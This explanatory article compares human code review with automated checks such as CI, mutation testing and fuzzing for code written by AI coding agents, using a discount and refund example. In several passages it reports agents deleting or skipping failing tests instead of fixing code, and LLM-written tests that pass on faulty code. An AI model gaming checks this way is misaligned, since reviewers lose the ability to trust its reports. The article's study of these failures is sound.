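# Human code review and automated verification of AI-written software

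## How AI-written code is produced and checked

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and retries on its own until it judges a programming task done. It usually produces a change to existing software, adding some lines and removing others. Before the change becomes part of the software, a person or a machine has to decide whether it is good enough to keep. In human review, a person other than the author reads the change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. In automated verification, a machine checks the change, most often by running the code and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers relied on both methods long before agents existed, and most teams still combine them.

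Agents have raised the amount of code that needs checking. On the code-sharing website GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes, submitted for checking) in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In April, Google put AI's share of its new code at 75%, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes some successes on tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

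### The life of a change

Suppose a fault in an online shop lets a customer enter the same ten-dollar discount code twice and get twenty dollars off. A manager writes a task for the agent: "Each discount code should count only once per order." That sentence is a specification, a statement of what the software should do. Specifications can also be tests or formulas in logic. The manager's specification is incomplete, as most are, because it leaves open whether a customer may combine two different codes and whether "SPRING10" and "spring10" are the same code.

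The agent works on its own copy of the code base, so its edits cannot yet reach customers. It searches for the files that deal with discounts and edits the function that adds a discount code to an order, so that the function first checks whether the customer has already used that code. It also writes a test, a short program that creates an order for $100, applies the discount code twice and checks that the total is $90. The test fails on the old version, where the total is $80, and passes on the new one. The agent then runs the shop's existing tests to check whether the edit has broken anything else.

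Next it records the edits as a commit (a saved set of changes with a short message), pushes the commit to the shared server and opens a pull request, which Meta calls a diff. The pull request shows every line removed or added, with a description and room for comments. Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the main version of the code. GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, about 3.5 million a day. EconoTimes points out that such totals measure activity and don't show whether the software was any good.

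Opening the pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically runs a fixed series of checks on every change. The service starts a clean machine, fetches the code with the proposed change, installs the other software the program needs, builds the program and runs the tests. If a step fails, the pull request shows a failure, and a team can set up its code base to block merging until the required checks pass. The name comes from a problem the practice addresses. Programmers who had worked apart for weeks used to integrate their versions all at once, and only then discovered that they did not fit together.

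CI is useful even when the agent has already run the tests, because the agent's copy of the code may contain a file or setting that exists nowhere else, and other people may have merged conflicting work in the meantime. CI can also run checks that the agent skipped. In its guide to reviewing AI-generated code, GitHub recommends automatic checks for style, security, code quality and coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests execute.

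Some products add automated checks before a person looks at the code. According to a summary by Plushcap (2026), GitHub's Copilot coding agent puts its changes through an automated Copilot review and scans them for security vulnerabilities and for secrets such as passwords before handing the pull request to the user.

A person then reviews the change, if the team requires it. GitHub's guide tells reviewers to start with the automated tests and analysis tools, then check whether the change solves the right problem and follows the project's conventions. It also tells them to confirm that any new software package exists, because language models sometimes invent package names. In the shop example, a reviewer might ask what happens to a code typed in lower case. The agent revises the function, CI runs again, and the reviewer approves the change and merges it.

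Merged code reaches customers only at release, when the shop installs the new version on the computers that serve its site. Many firms release in stages: they send a small share of users to the new version, watch the error rate, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. If something goes wrong, they can roll back, which means reinstalling the previous version. A rollback does not undo what the faulty code did while it ran. If the shop charged customers the wrong amount for an hour, someone still has to find and correct those orders.

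### The inner loop and the outer loop

This history involves two loops. In the inner loop, the agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. When a test fails, it typically prints the expected value, the actual value and the place in the code where the comparison failed. The agent's software adds this output to the language model's input, and the model generates its next edit from that input. Such output is a feedback signal, meaning information from a check that is used to decide what the agent tries next, which changes a team keeps, or which behaviour a developer trains a model to repeat.

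One turn of the inner loop may take only seconds, so an agent can go through many of them before anyone sees the result. The loop ends when the agent judges the task done, reaches a limit on time or cost, or gets stuck and asks for help. Judging the task done needs particular care because the same agent wrote the code, so some engineers give that decision to a separate agent. *Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), calls this separate agent a judge and treats it as a central part of any system that prompts agents automatically.

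The outer loop of submitting, reviewing and revising starts when the agent opens the pull request. Each turn requires a CI run and, where the team keeps human review, some of a person's time. A reviewer may write that a function belongs in another part of the program, or that the shop already has a function that does the same job. The agent cannot run anything to check whether its revision satisfies such a comment, as it could with a failing test.

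A human author can usually tell a reviewer which alternatives they considered and why they dropped them. An agent may produce similar reasoning while it works, but Osmani observes that this reasoning usually disappears once the change is made, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose from the code. Osmani proposes having the agent attach a log of its decisions to the pull request. Such a log would help answer questions about how the agent carried out the task, but whether the task was worth doing is a question for whoever set it.

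The boundary between the loops depends on how a team sets up its tools. If CI failures go straight back to the agent, and the agent revises the pull request until CI passes, CI is in effect part of the inner loop. The same is true of comments from another AI system. A team can keep moving checks into the inner loop this way until no one on the team sees a change before customers do.

### Where a person can stand

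A human filter is any point at which a person can stop or correct work before it goes on. A filter can come before, during or after the agent's work.

A person can write the specification and vet the tests before the AI writes any code. The shop's manager could have settled the question of lower-case codes in half a sentence, before any code depended on the answer. Osmani describes a developer who has moved most of the effort to this stage. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now builds software alone, runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and has largely stopped reviewing their code. Instead, Chen writes detailed plans that the agents work from for hours. A plan can only cover what its writer thought of, so unforeseen cases turn up later, in code the writer may never read.

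A person can steer an agent while it works, for example by watching its commands as they run, interrupting a wrong approach, or answering its questions. Steering can be continuous, as when a programmer sits with one agent, or occasional. Chen steers only when an agent gets stuck and escalates the problem. This makes it possible to run so many agents at once, but it misses agents that are on the wrong track and don't register as stuck.

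Once the code is written, a person can review the actual change instead of having to imagine it. Google's 75% figure refers to code that its engineers approve. Osmani maintains open-source projects that receive more pull requests in a day than one person could read carefully in an evening. He has agents sort them by risk but decides himself what to merge.

A person can also review finished work by judging its results, without reading any code. According to OpenAI's account of its own research, people there set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Each of these decisions is a human check, but a subtle fault in one function could get past all of them.

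### The kinds of checker

Checkers differ in what they examine and what they need to be given first. A person reading the change needs the least preparation, and can notice a missing requirement or object that the shop should not have discount codes at all. How reliably people find faults by reading is a separate question.

An execution-based check is a program that runs the code and compares its behavior with what is expected. The shop's test is one, with an input (the same code, twice) and an expected result (90 dollars). The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. Here it is a number that the agent wrote into the test. It could also be an older version of the program whose output the new version must match, or a general rule, such as that the program must never crash. A test covers only the inputs it runs, and its verdict is wrong if its oracle is wrong.

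Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it. The simplest tools, called linters, enforce style rules and flag suspicious code, such as a variable that the program sets but never uses. Type checkers find places where the code treats one kind of data as another, such as a word as a number. Other tools, such as CodeQL, which GitHub's guide recommends, look for patterns that often make software insecure. Static analysis can cover parts of the program that no test reaches, but a general-purpose tool has no information about how this particular shop wants its discount codes to work.

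A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee but requires the most preparation. Someone must first write the specification in formal logic, stating that for every order and every sequence of codes, each code lowers the total at most once. A person or an AI system then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets this specification, and the proof checker, itself a program, verifies every step. A valid proof covers all possible inputs, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs. But the proof establishes only the stated property. If the specification treats "SPRING10" and "spring10" as different codes, the proof can be valid even though the shop gives the discount twice.

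Finally, an AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it or decides whether to accept it, usually without running it. It can read a plain-language specification and comment on almost anything in the change, as a human reviewer can, and a team can use it on every pull request at any hour, as with a linter. Its output is a judgement that is not backed by an observed result or a proof.

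### False passes and false rejections

Each of these checkers can accept a faulty change (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false rejection).

Suppose the agent's new function treats "SPRING10" and "spring10" as different codes, although the shop wants capitalization ignored. The test that enters "SPRING10" twice passes, as do all the older tests, but a customer who types the code once in capitals and once in lower case still gets twenty dollars off. This is a false pass, and a reviewer who reads the function without thinking of capitalization will produce another. Now suppose an older test passes only if the shop responds to a repeated code with the exact words "Code already used", but the agent's version displays "This code is already in your basket". If nobody cares about the wording, the failure is a false rejection. Tests that depend on timing also cause false rejections, because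 they sometimes fail on correct code.

A check's false pass rate is the share of faulty changes it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound changes it rejects. The share of merged changes that are faulty depends on both rates and on how many of the incoming changes are faulty. Suppose a check has a false pass rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%. If 200 of 1,000 incoming changes are faulty, it passes 20 faulty changes and 760 sound ones, so about 2.6% of what passes is faulty. If 500 are faulty, the same check passes 50 faulty changes and 475 sound ones, and the share rises to about 9.5%.

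Requiring a change to pass a second check tends to reduce false passes and increase false rejections. If both checks have the rates above and err independently, the false pass rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the false rejection rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. This calculation depends heavily on independence, because two checks that miss exactly the same faults let through as many faulty changes as one.

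Retrying makes faulty code more likely to pass a check, because an agent in its inner loop keeps trying until the check passes. If it makes ten different faulty attempts, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. False rejections are also harmful, because they push the agent to change code that was already correct. An agent may also change the test. GitHub's guide warns reviewers to look for tests that were deleted or are now skipped when the agent should have fixed the problem.

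Both definitions assume that a change either is or isn't faulty. In the shop's case, that depends on what the manager wanted, and the manager may not have thought about capital letters until a reviewer asked. To measure either rate, a researcher needs a verdict on each change from a source other than the check being studied, such as a more thorough set of tests, an expert's reading or the faults that users later report. Those sources also produce false passes and false rejections.

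## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Teams want review to do more than find faults, so a reviewer's false pass rate is not enough to judge it by. Tests can take over only some of those other purposes.

### What review is for

Most people would name finding defects as the first purpose of review. A reviewer of the online shop's discount function looks for orders whose totals it would get wrong. A test also finds wrong totals, for the inputs it runs, and a team can rerun it on every later change with almost no effort.

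Reviewers also keep code maintainable, meaning easy to understand and change. Suppose the agent wrote its own routine for comparing discount codes although the shop already had one. Every test passes, but the next programmer who changes how the shop compares codes has to find and edit both routines. Static analysis can flag duplicated text, but it helps little in judging whether a function belongs in another file or has a misleading name.

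Tests can also pass when the change solves the wrong problem. If the manager wanted to stop customers from combining discounts at all, a test that enters one code twice confirms only that the agent solved a narrower problem. Once someone has asked the manager what was intended, a programmer can write a test based on the answer.

Review also spreads knowledge: the reviewer learns how the new function works, and the author learns the project's conventions from the comments. It makes someone answerable as well, because an approval attaches a person's name to the decision, so colleagues know whom to ask when the shop overcharges a customer. A good test helps newcomers a little by documenting what the code should do, but it doesn't explain why the team accepted the change.

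### Evidence from before coding agents

The first influential measurements came from IBM. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described formal inspections, in which a small team with fixed roles (a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester) prepared separately, then met to review a design or program. The team sorted the errors by type so managers could see where errors came from. Fagan compared inspected code with code that programmers had checked in walk-throughs, a looser kind of group reading. The inspected code had 38% fewer errors in the following seven months of testing, and coding productivity was 23% higher. These figures come from one company's projects and from a process that would be unfamiliar to most teams today, in which four people met in a room to discuss code that nobody had yet tested.

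About a decade later, Basili and Selby (1985) at the University of Maryland compared reading code with running it. For *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, which appeared in a journal in 1987, they asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults using three techniques. In code reading, the participants worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, dividing them into groups that the program should treat alike and trying values at the edges of each group. In structural testing, they chose inputs until the tests had executed every statement.

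The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading than by functional or structural testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and beat structural testing, while in another the techniques did not differ. Readers found more interface faults, which are mistakes in how parts of a program pass data to each other, while functional testers found more faults in the program's branching. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers least accurately.

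*A comparison of software verification techniques*, a NASA report on a controlled experiment with the same techniques, probably covers part of the same study. It ranks code reading best at detecting faults and lowest in cost. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* reports that inspection finds about 80% more faults per hour than testing, citing Basili and Selby together with a 1989 paper on inspections. That speed comparison is out of date, since an agent can now write and run a test in seconds. The difference in the kinds of fault each method finds is more likely to have lasted, and it is the better reason to use both.

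By 2013 most firms had replaced inspection meetings with comments typed into a web page. Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). According to a summary by the software firm Code Climate, they surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, interviewed 17 developers and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small ones, while 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviewers also passed on knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and proposed other solutions. Their main difficulty was understanding the change.

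Davila and Nunes (2021) also concluded, in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, that most problems fixed during review concern evolvability, which is roughly what other researchers call maintainability. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) had put the share at about three quarters of the defects found in both industrial and student reviews. These figures cover only what reviewers found, so they don't show how many functional faults reviewers missed. They do suggest that replacing review with tests would remove a large amount of feedback that tests don't provide.

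Reviewers also need to read slowly to be effective. Fagan planned for an inspection team to cover about 150 lines of code an hour, so a 1,500-line change would take ten hours. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied records from a course in which programmers log their own work, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for a person reviewing alone. At that pace, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in code but still missed a large minority. The share of useful comments also fell as a change touched more files, according to a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026).

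Complexity has a similar effect. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review a set of changes that included a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and the researchers controlled whether the revision was correct. Participants who saw complex code accepted incorrect revisions more often.

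### Who reviews agents' changes

Most of what researchers know about human review of agents' work comes from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used it to examine 33,596 pull requests by agents in repositories (shared code bases) with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI systems alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034 (31%). The paper's text gives this last share as 40.34%, which is evidently an error, because the paper's table agrees with the counts.

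Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within a set of repositories that had both:

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with any recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Share with at least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
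| Share of reviewed pull requests that only people reviewed | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Share of human comments that steer an AI system | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in review about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code, although the first column alone would suggest that they largely ignore agents' work. They did different things in those reviews, however. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were steering, such as telling an agent to fix a style error or run the tests again. Steering can result from careful reading or be a reflex after a failed check.

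Even the remaining comments may overstate how much evaluation took place. The researchers' software sorted comments by matching word patterns, and it counted anything that was neither steering nor a command to other automated tools as human review, including "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks". However, the count leaves out careful reviews by maintainers who merged a change without commenting. The comparison also does not adjust for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes.

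Human reviewers sometimes give an agent information it may not have looked for. Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing functions, files or other items outside the proposed change. One reviewer pointed an agent that was editing documentation to a more commonly used version of a function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. The search missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher. These references were more common in larger repositories. People's pull requests showed much the same pattern, so it is not clear that agents need this help more than human authors do.

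### What reviewers say they require

Repository records contain little about why a reviewer approved a change. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Almost 65% said they start out trusting the AI's code less, 24% said they trust both equally, and 11% said they trust the AI's code more.

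When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41% of respondents chose tests of the risky behavior for code written by a person, but only 24% did for AI-written code. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases was 29% for a person's code and 55% for AI-written code. Yet respondents were also more likely to run or inspect the tests when an AI had written the code. They seem to use tests to investigate the change without accepting a pass as proof. That is sensible if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, because one oversight, like the one about capital letters in the shop example, can affect both.

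Respondents were also stricter about remaining doubts. If they could not verify one part of a change in time, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a person's. Similarly, 29% said they would stop reviewing an AI's pull request because nobody clearly owned the change, compared with 15% for a person's. The questionnaire put the two kinds of author side by side, which may have encouraged people to describe a contrast, and they could act differently during a busy workday.

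The companion paper *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners do not reject AI-written changes as such. They want a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, validation beyond CI, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasons and the evidence, work the paper calls "reviewability debt". Like the first paper, it reports on 239 practitioners in 31 countries, apparently from the same survey, so the agreement between the two adds no independent support.

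Projects have begun to shift the work back to contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found rules on AI use in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About three quarters of those policies required a human to be involved, and half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The influx of AI-generated contributions may have hurt newcomers. The same paper cites an estimate by Afroz and colleagues that the influx lowered one-time contributors' merge rate by 18%.

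### Why fluent code is harder to judge

Muddled names and leftover fragments in human-written code suggest that the author hurried, so a reviewer can slow down where they appear. A language model tends to produce clear names, regular layout and helpful comments whether or not the logic is right, so these signs are much less useful for reviewing its code.

Suppose the shop's agent adds a function called "normalize_code", with a comment explaining that it makes discount codes comparable. The function removes stray spaces but doesn't change capital letters. A reviewer who knows that codes need normalizing sees the right name in the right place and may never check what the function does. If it had been called "fix2", the reviewer would have had to read the function to find out what it was for.

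For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and online discussions, and used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. From these labels they built a diagram of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Practitioners in the sample say that polished code makes people read less deeply and therefore find fewer faults. As one put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". They also say that suspicion makes people read more slowly and catch more. The diagram records what practitioners believe, and the sample overrepresents early adopters and people selling tools. The researchers present the relationships as hypotheses to test.

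Reviewers may also have no one who can explain the intent behind AI-written code. As Osmani observed, an agent's reasoning usually disappears once it has made the change, and the person who submitted the code may not be able to supply it. The reviewer then loses a conversation that could have exposed a mistake or an unstated requirement. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 71% said they ask a human author for clarification when checking difficult logic, but only 50% said they ask the person who prompted an AI.

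In the same survey, 158 people said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Of these, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 30% unclear intent, and 29% code that looked right but was wrong. Deceptively plausible code is therefore only part of the problem. A function can be correct and still break an unwritten project rule, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule won't catch the violation by reading more slowly.

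### Do reviewers rubber-stamp?

People who see one good change after another from an agent may gradually start to rubber-stamp them, approving changes without really examining them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this on AIDev in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal stages. From the first stage to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

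A general loss of strictness does not explain this, because approvals of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months. The size of agents' changes also stayed about the same. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more and commenting less would be reasonable. The researchers tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the calendar date and found that experience mattered more. The two would be hard to separate convincingly, since they increase together and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

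Approvals may also rise with experience because people who have worked with an agent for months have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them, so more of its changes deserve approval. Even in the latest stage, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval, so reviewers do not seem to have been approving everything without scrutiny.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, weakens the case further. It measured the comments' variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code and suggestions for action. None of the four declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Together the two papers suggest that people commented less often but just as specifically. However, comments can't show how carefully someone read a change they didn't comment on, which is where rubber-stamping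 would occur.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose what people see. In their experiment, Singh and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the suggested revision and told others that an AI had. The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, and the effect of complexity did not clearly depend on the label.

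*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a bias against AI. The researchers gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, each with two possible fixes that had passed the relevant tests. After participants chose a fix, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Language models had written both. Most participants ignored the information, but some switched to the fix they now believed was human, and a few gave that as their reason.

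These experiments don't support the idea that people are less strict with code because they know an AI wrote it. They don't rule out that people become careless with practice, since both tested single decisions and didn't follow reviewers over months of work. The best-supported danger is that people accept more wrong code when the code is complex, whoever they think wrote it.

### Why studies of the same data disagree

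Agarwal and colleagues report that researchers using AIDev disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, whether maintainers accept them more or less often, and how much effort goes into reviewing them. They attribute much of this disagreement to the choice of agents, repositories and minimum thresholds. In Duma and colleagues' data, for example, 39% of agents' pull requests have a recorded review in one set of repositories and 71% in another.

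Measured review rates also depend on what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. *Habituation at the Gate* counts that approval as a review, which raises its approval rate. It is also unclear how to classify the developer who started the agent. Agents' changes look well supervised if that person's approval counts as independent review, but poorly supervised if it counts as an author approving their own work. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of a different collection of GitHub data, this choice determined whether the rate of independent review was higher or lower for agents' changes than for people's.

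That collection also covers a later period. The reviews in *Habituation at the Gate* date from January to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for people's changes. They present this as contrary to the habituation finding, but both can be true, because a project may send more changes to human reviewers while each reviewer looks less closely.

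None of these records includes an independent check of whether the approved changes were faulty, so none of them can be used to calculate a false pass rate. A team could measure its own rate by slipping changes with known faults into the ordinary review queue, blocking their release, and counting how many its reviewers approve. Repeating this every few months would show whether the reviewers were becoming less careful or the agents' changes contained fewer faults.

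## What running the code can and cannot show

A test suite makes the same comparisons on the thousandth change as on the first, whereas a human reviewer might get careless with practice. But the suite makes only the comparisons that somebody wrote into it, so a fault outside them gets through every time.

### Input, run, oracle, verdict

Suppose the online shop gives refunds for up to 30 days. The agent writes a function that takes the number of days since the purchase and allows a refund if days ≤ 30. It also writes three tests, which check that the function allows a refund on days 0 and 10 and refuses one on day 40. The test for day 40 shows the four parts of an execution-based check: the input is 40, the run produces "refuse", the oracle is the "refuse" that the agent wrote into the test, and the verdict is a pass because the two match.

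These tests check only a sample of the function's behavior. A computer could try every number of days up to a year almost instantly, but few functions are this simple. If the rule also depended on 200 countries, 10 payment methods and 10,000 possible prices, there would be more than 7 billion combinations. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) notes that running every case is generally infeasible. Testers therefore try to run the most informative cases first.

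Programmers test the cases that occur to them rather than a random sample of the cases customers will encounter. A polling firm can calculate a margin of error because it picks people at random, but even if every test passes, a software team can't work out from that how often the program will be right for its customers.

### Where the right answer comes from

Finding inputs is usually easier than finding a trustworthy oracle. According to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the oracle problem is that many systems have no easy way to tell whether an output is right without doing the same work again. The refund rule is a simple case because anyone who knows the policy can say what should happen on day 40. A program that forecasts next month's refunds has no oracle until that month is over.

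Even the refund rule is hard to check when one agent writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the manager asked for refunds "within 30 days", and the agent took this to mean fewer than 30, so it wrote `days < 30`. If the agent then works out the correct result for day 30 by reading its own function, it will write a test that checks for a refusal, and the test will pass. This is worse than having no test, because when someone later corrects the function, the test will fail and a programmer will have to find out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

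In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged pull requests from three scientific software projects and put small faults into the new code, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. They then gave a language model the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and revised it up to six times, until the test passed and covered those lines.

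Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the resulting tests protected the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. Most of the rest had the same result on both versions. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did so.

The design makes this outcome likely, because the model was given no requirements and kept revising any test that failed on the faulty code. But tools that generate tests from existing code work in much the same way. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which writing tests from faulty code instead of correct code cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

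A model may write better test oracles when it has the requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) wrote out the requirement behind each of 10 real bugs in a Java library and had five language models generate oracles from them. The oracles agreed more with the requirement than with the program under test. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that oracles depend heavily on what the test writer reads.

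Some teams therefore keep the tests away from the agent that writes the code. The software consultancy codecentric, which saw an agent delete its own tests in a client project, recommends tests that describe the program's behavior from the user's side and that the agent cannot read or change. This stops the agent from copying its code into the tests, but a separate test writer can still misread the same sentence, so somebody has to ask the manager whether day 30 counts.

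### Coverage and mutation testing

A team that can't inspect every test may want a number for how good the tests are. The most common one is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. The refund function is a single comparison, so any one of its three tests gives 100% coverage.

Coverage is easy to measure because it needs no oracle, but this also limits what it can show. A test that runs a function without checking the result raises coverage as much as a careful test does. Low coverage is useful to know about because it means that no test has run some of the code, but high coverage is much less informative. As Charoosaei and colleagues point out, a test with a wrong expectation also covers the faulty lines, so judging AI-written tests by coverage also gives bad tests high scores.

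Mutation testing is more demanding. It measures a test suite by planting known faults, as a team could do to measure its human reviewers. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small alteration, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

The table below shows four mutants of the refund function. Results in bold differ from the original function's, so a test for that day would fail.

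| Version | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 30 | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: days ≤ 30 | allow | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
| days < 30 | allow | allow | refuse | **refuse** | refuse |
| days ≤ 31 | allow | allow | refuse | allow | **allow** |
| days ≥ 30 | **refuse** | **refuse** | **allow** | allow | **allow** |
| always allow | allow | allow | **allow** | allow | **allow** |

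The agent's three tests catch "days ≥ 30" and "always allow" but miss the other two mutants, so the mutation score is 50% despite full coverage. Each missed mutant is wrong on only one day, at the edge of the refund window. Adding tests for days 30 and 31 raises the score to 100%. These two boundary tests alone would have caught all four mutants. The older tests are still worth keeping, because a function that allows refunds only on day 30 would pass both boundary tests but fail the older tests on days 0 and 10.

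Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave the same as the original code, so they are not faults and no test can detect them. For example, changing "days ≤ 30" to "days < 31" has no effect if days is a whole number. A tool that counted such a mutant as a miss would understate the test suite's quality, but no general method can identify every equivalent mutant. Charoosaei and colleagues worked around this by keeping a mutant only if a language model could write a test that passed on the original and failed on the mutant.

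A more serious limitation is that mutation testing treats the original program as correct. Suppose the manager wanted "days ≤ 30", but the agent wrote "days < 30" by mistake and a test expects a refusal on day 30. The version the manager wanted is then one of the mutants, and when the test fails on it, the tool counts this as a success. A high mutation score means that the tests detect changes to the program's current behavior, whether or not anyone wants that behavior.

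*Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) includes mutation testing in a set of automatic gates for agents' changes, along with ordinary tests and tests of general rules. Osmani cares less about the number of gates than about whether they are hard enough to pass. The mutation score is a fair measure of how hard a test suite is to pass, as long as someone has also checked the expected results.

### Rules instead of examples

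In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. A rule for the refund function could be that it allows refunds from day 0 through day 30 and refuses them on every later day. With this rule as the oracle, trying each day from 0 to 365 catches all four mutants, including the two that the agent's tests missed.

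Random inputs are less dependable here. If the tool draws 100 days at random from that range, it has only about a 24% chance of including day 30, so it would usually miss "days < 30". A programmer can raise that chance by having the tool favor values near the limits, which amounts to automating the boundary tests.

This rule also repeats the formula in the code. If the agent writes both and misunderstands the policy, both will be wrong in the same way. Some rules avoid this by leaving out the disputed number. For example, if the function refuses a refund on some day, it must refuse on every later day. This rule catches the mutant "days ≥ 30", which refuses on day 29 and allows on day 30. It misses the other three mutants, which never allow a refund after refusing one on an earlier day. Researchers call a rule that relates the results of several runs a metamorphic relation. It requires less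 knowledge of the right answer and so finds fewer faults.

Language models can propose rules of this kind from a plain-language description. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), rules that models wrote about functions' outputs caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Some of the models were from the GPT-4 generation, so current models may well do better.

Fuzzing uses an even simpler rule. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and checks that the program does not crash, hang or corrupt its memory. Nobody has to work out the correct output for any input, so a fuzzer can run unattended for days. It is especially good at finding inputs that no programmer would have thought of, such as a file whose header gives an absurd length.

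A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss wrong answers. It might try the refund function with −1 days since purchase, which could happen if a customer's time zone puts the purchase on tomorrow's date. The function allows the refund without crashing, so the fuzzer reports no problem unless someone has added a rule about negative days.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their results, so each serves as an oracle for the other. If the shop were rewriting its refund system in another programming language, it could run all of last year's requests through both versions. That would catch every mutant in the table, provided that the requests included one made on day 30 and one made on day 31. The method doesn't need a written policy, which makes it very useful for old software whose rules nobody remembers.

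When a new program is checked by comparing its output with the old program's, the old program's faults are treated as correct behavior, and intended changes look like faults. If the refund window was extended from 14 days to 30, every request from day 15 to day 30 produces a difference that somebody has to recognize as deliberate. Comparing more programs helps only to the extent that they fail independently. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) treats agreement among several accepted programs as observational evidence rather than proof that they meet the specification, and adds a separate human audit.

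### Customers as testers

A staged release also checks a change by running it. Customers supply real inputs in realistic proportions, and the change runs on the shop's real machines with its real data. The oracle is usually a comparison with the previous version, in which the team watches whether errors, complaints or the number of approved refunds move away from their usual level.

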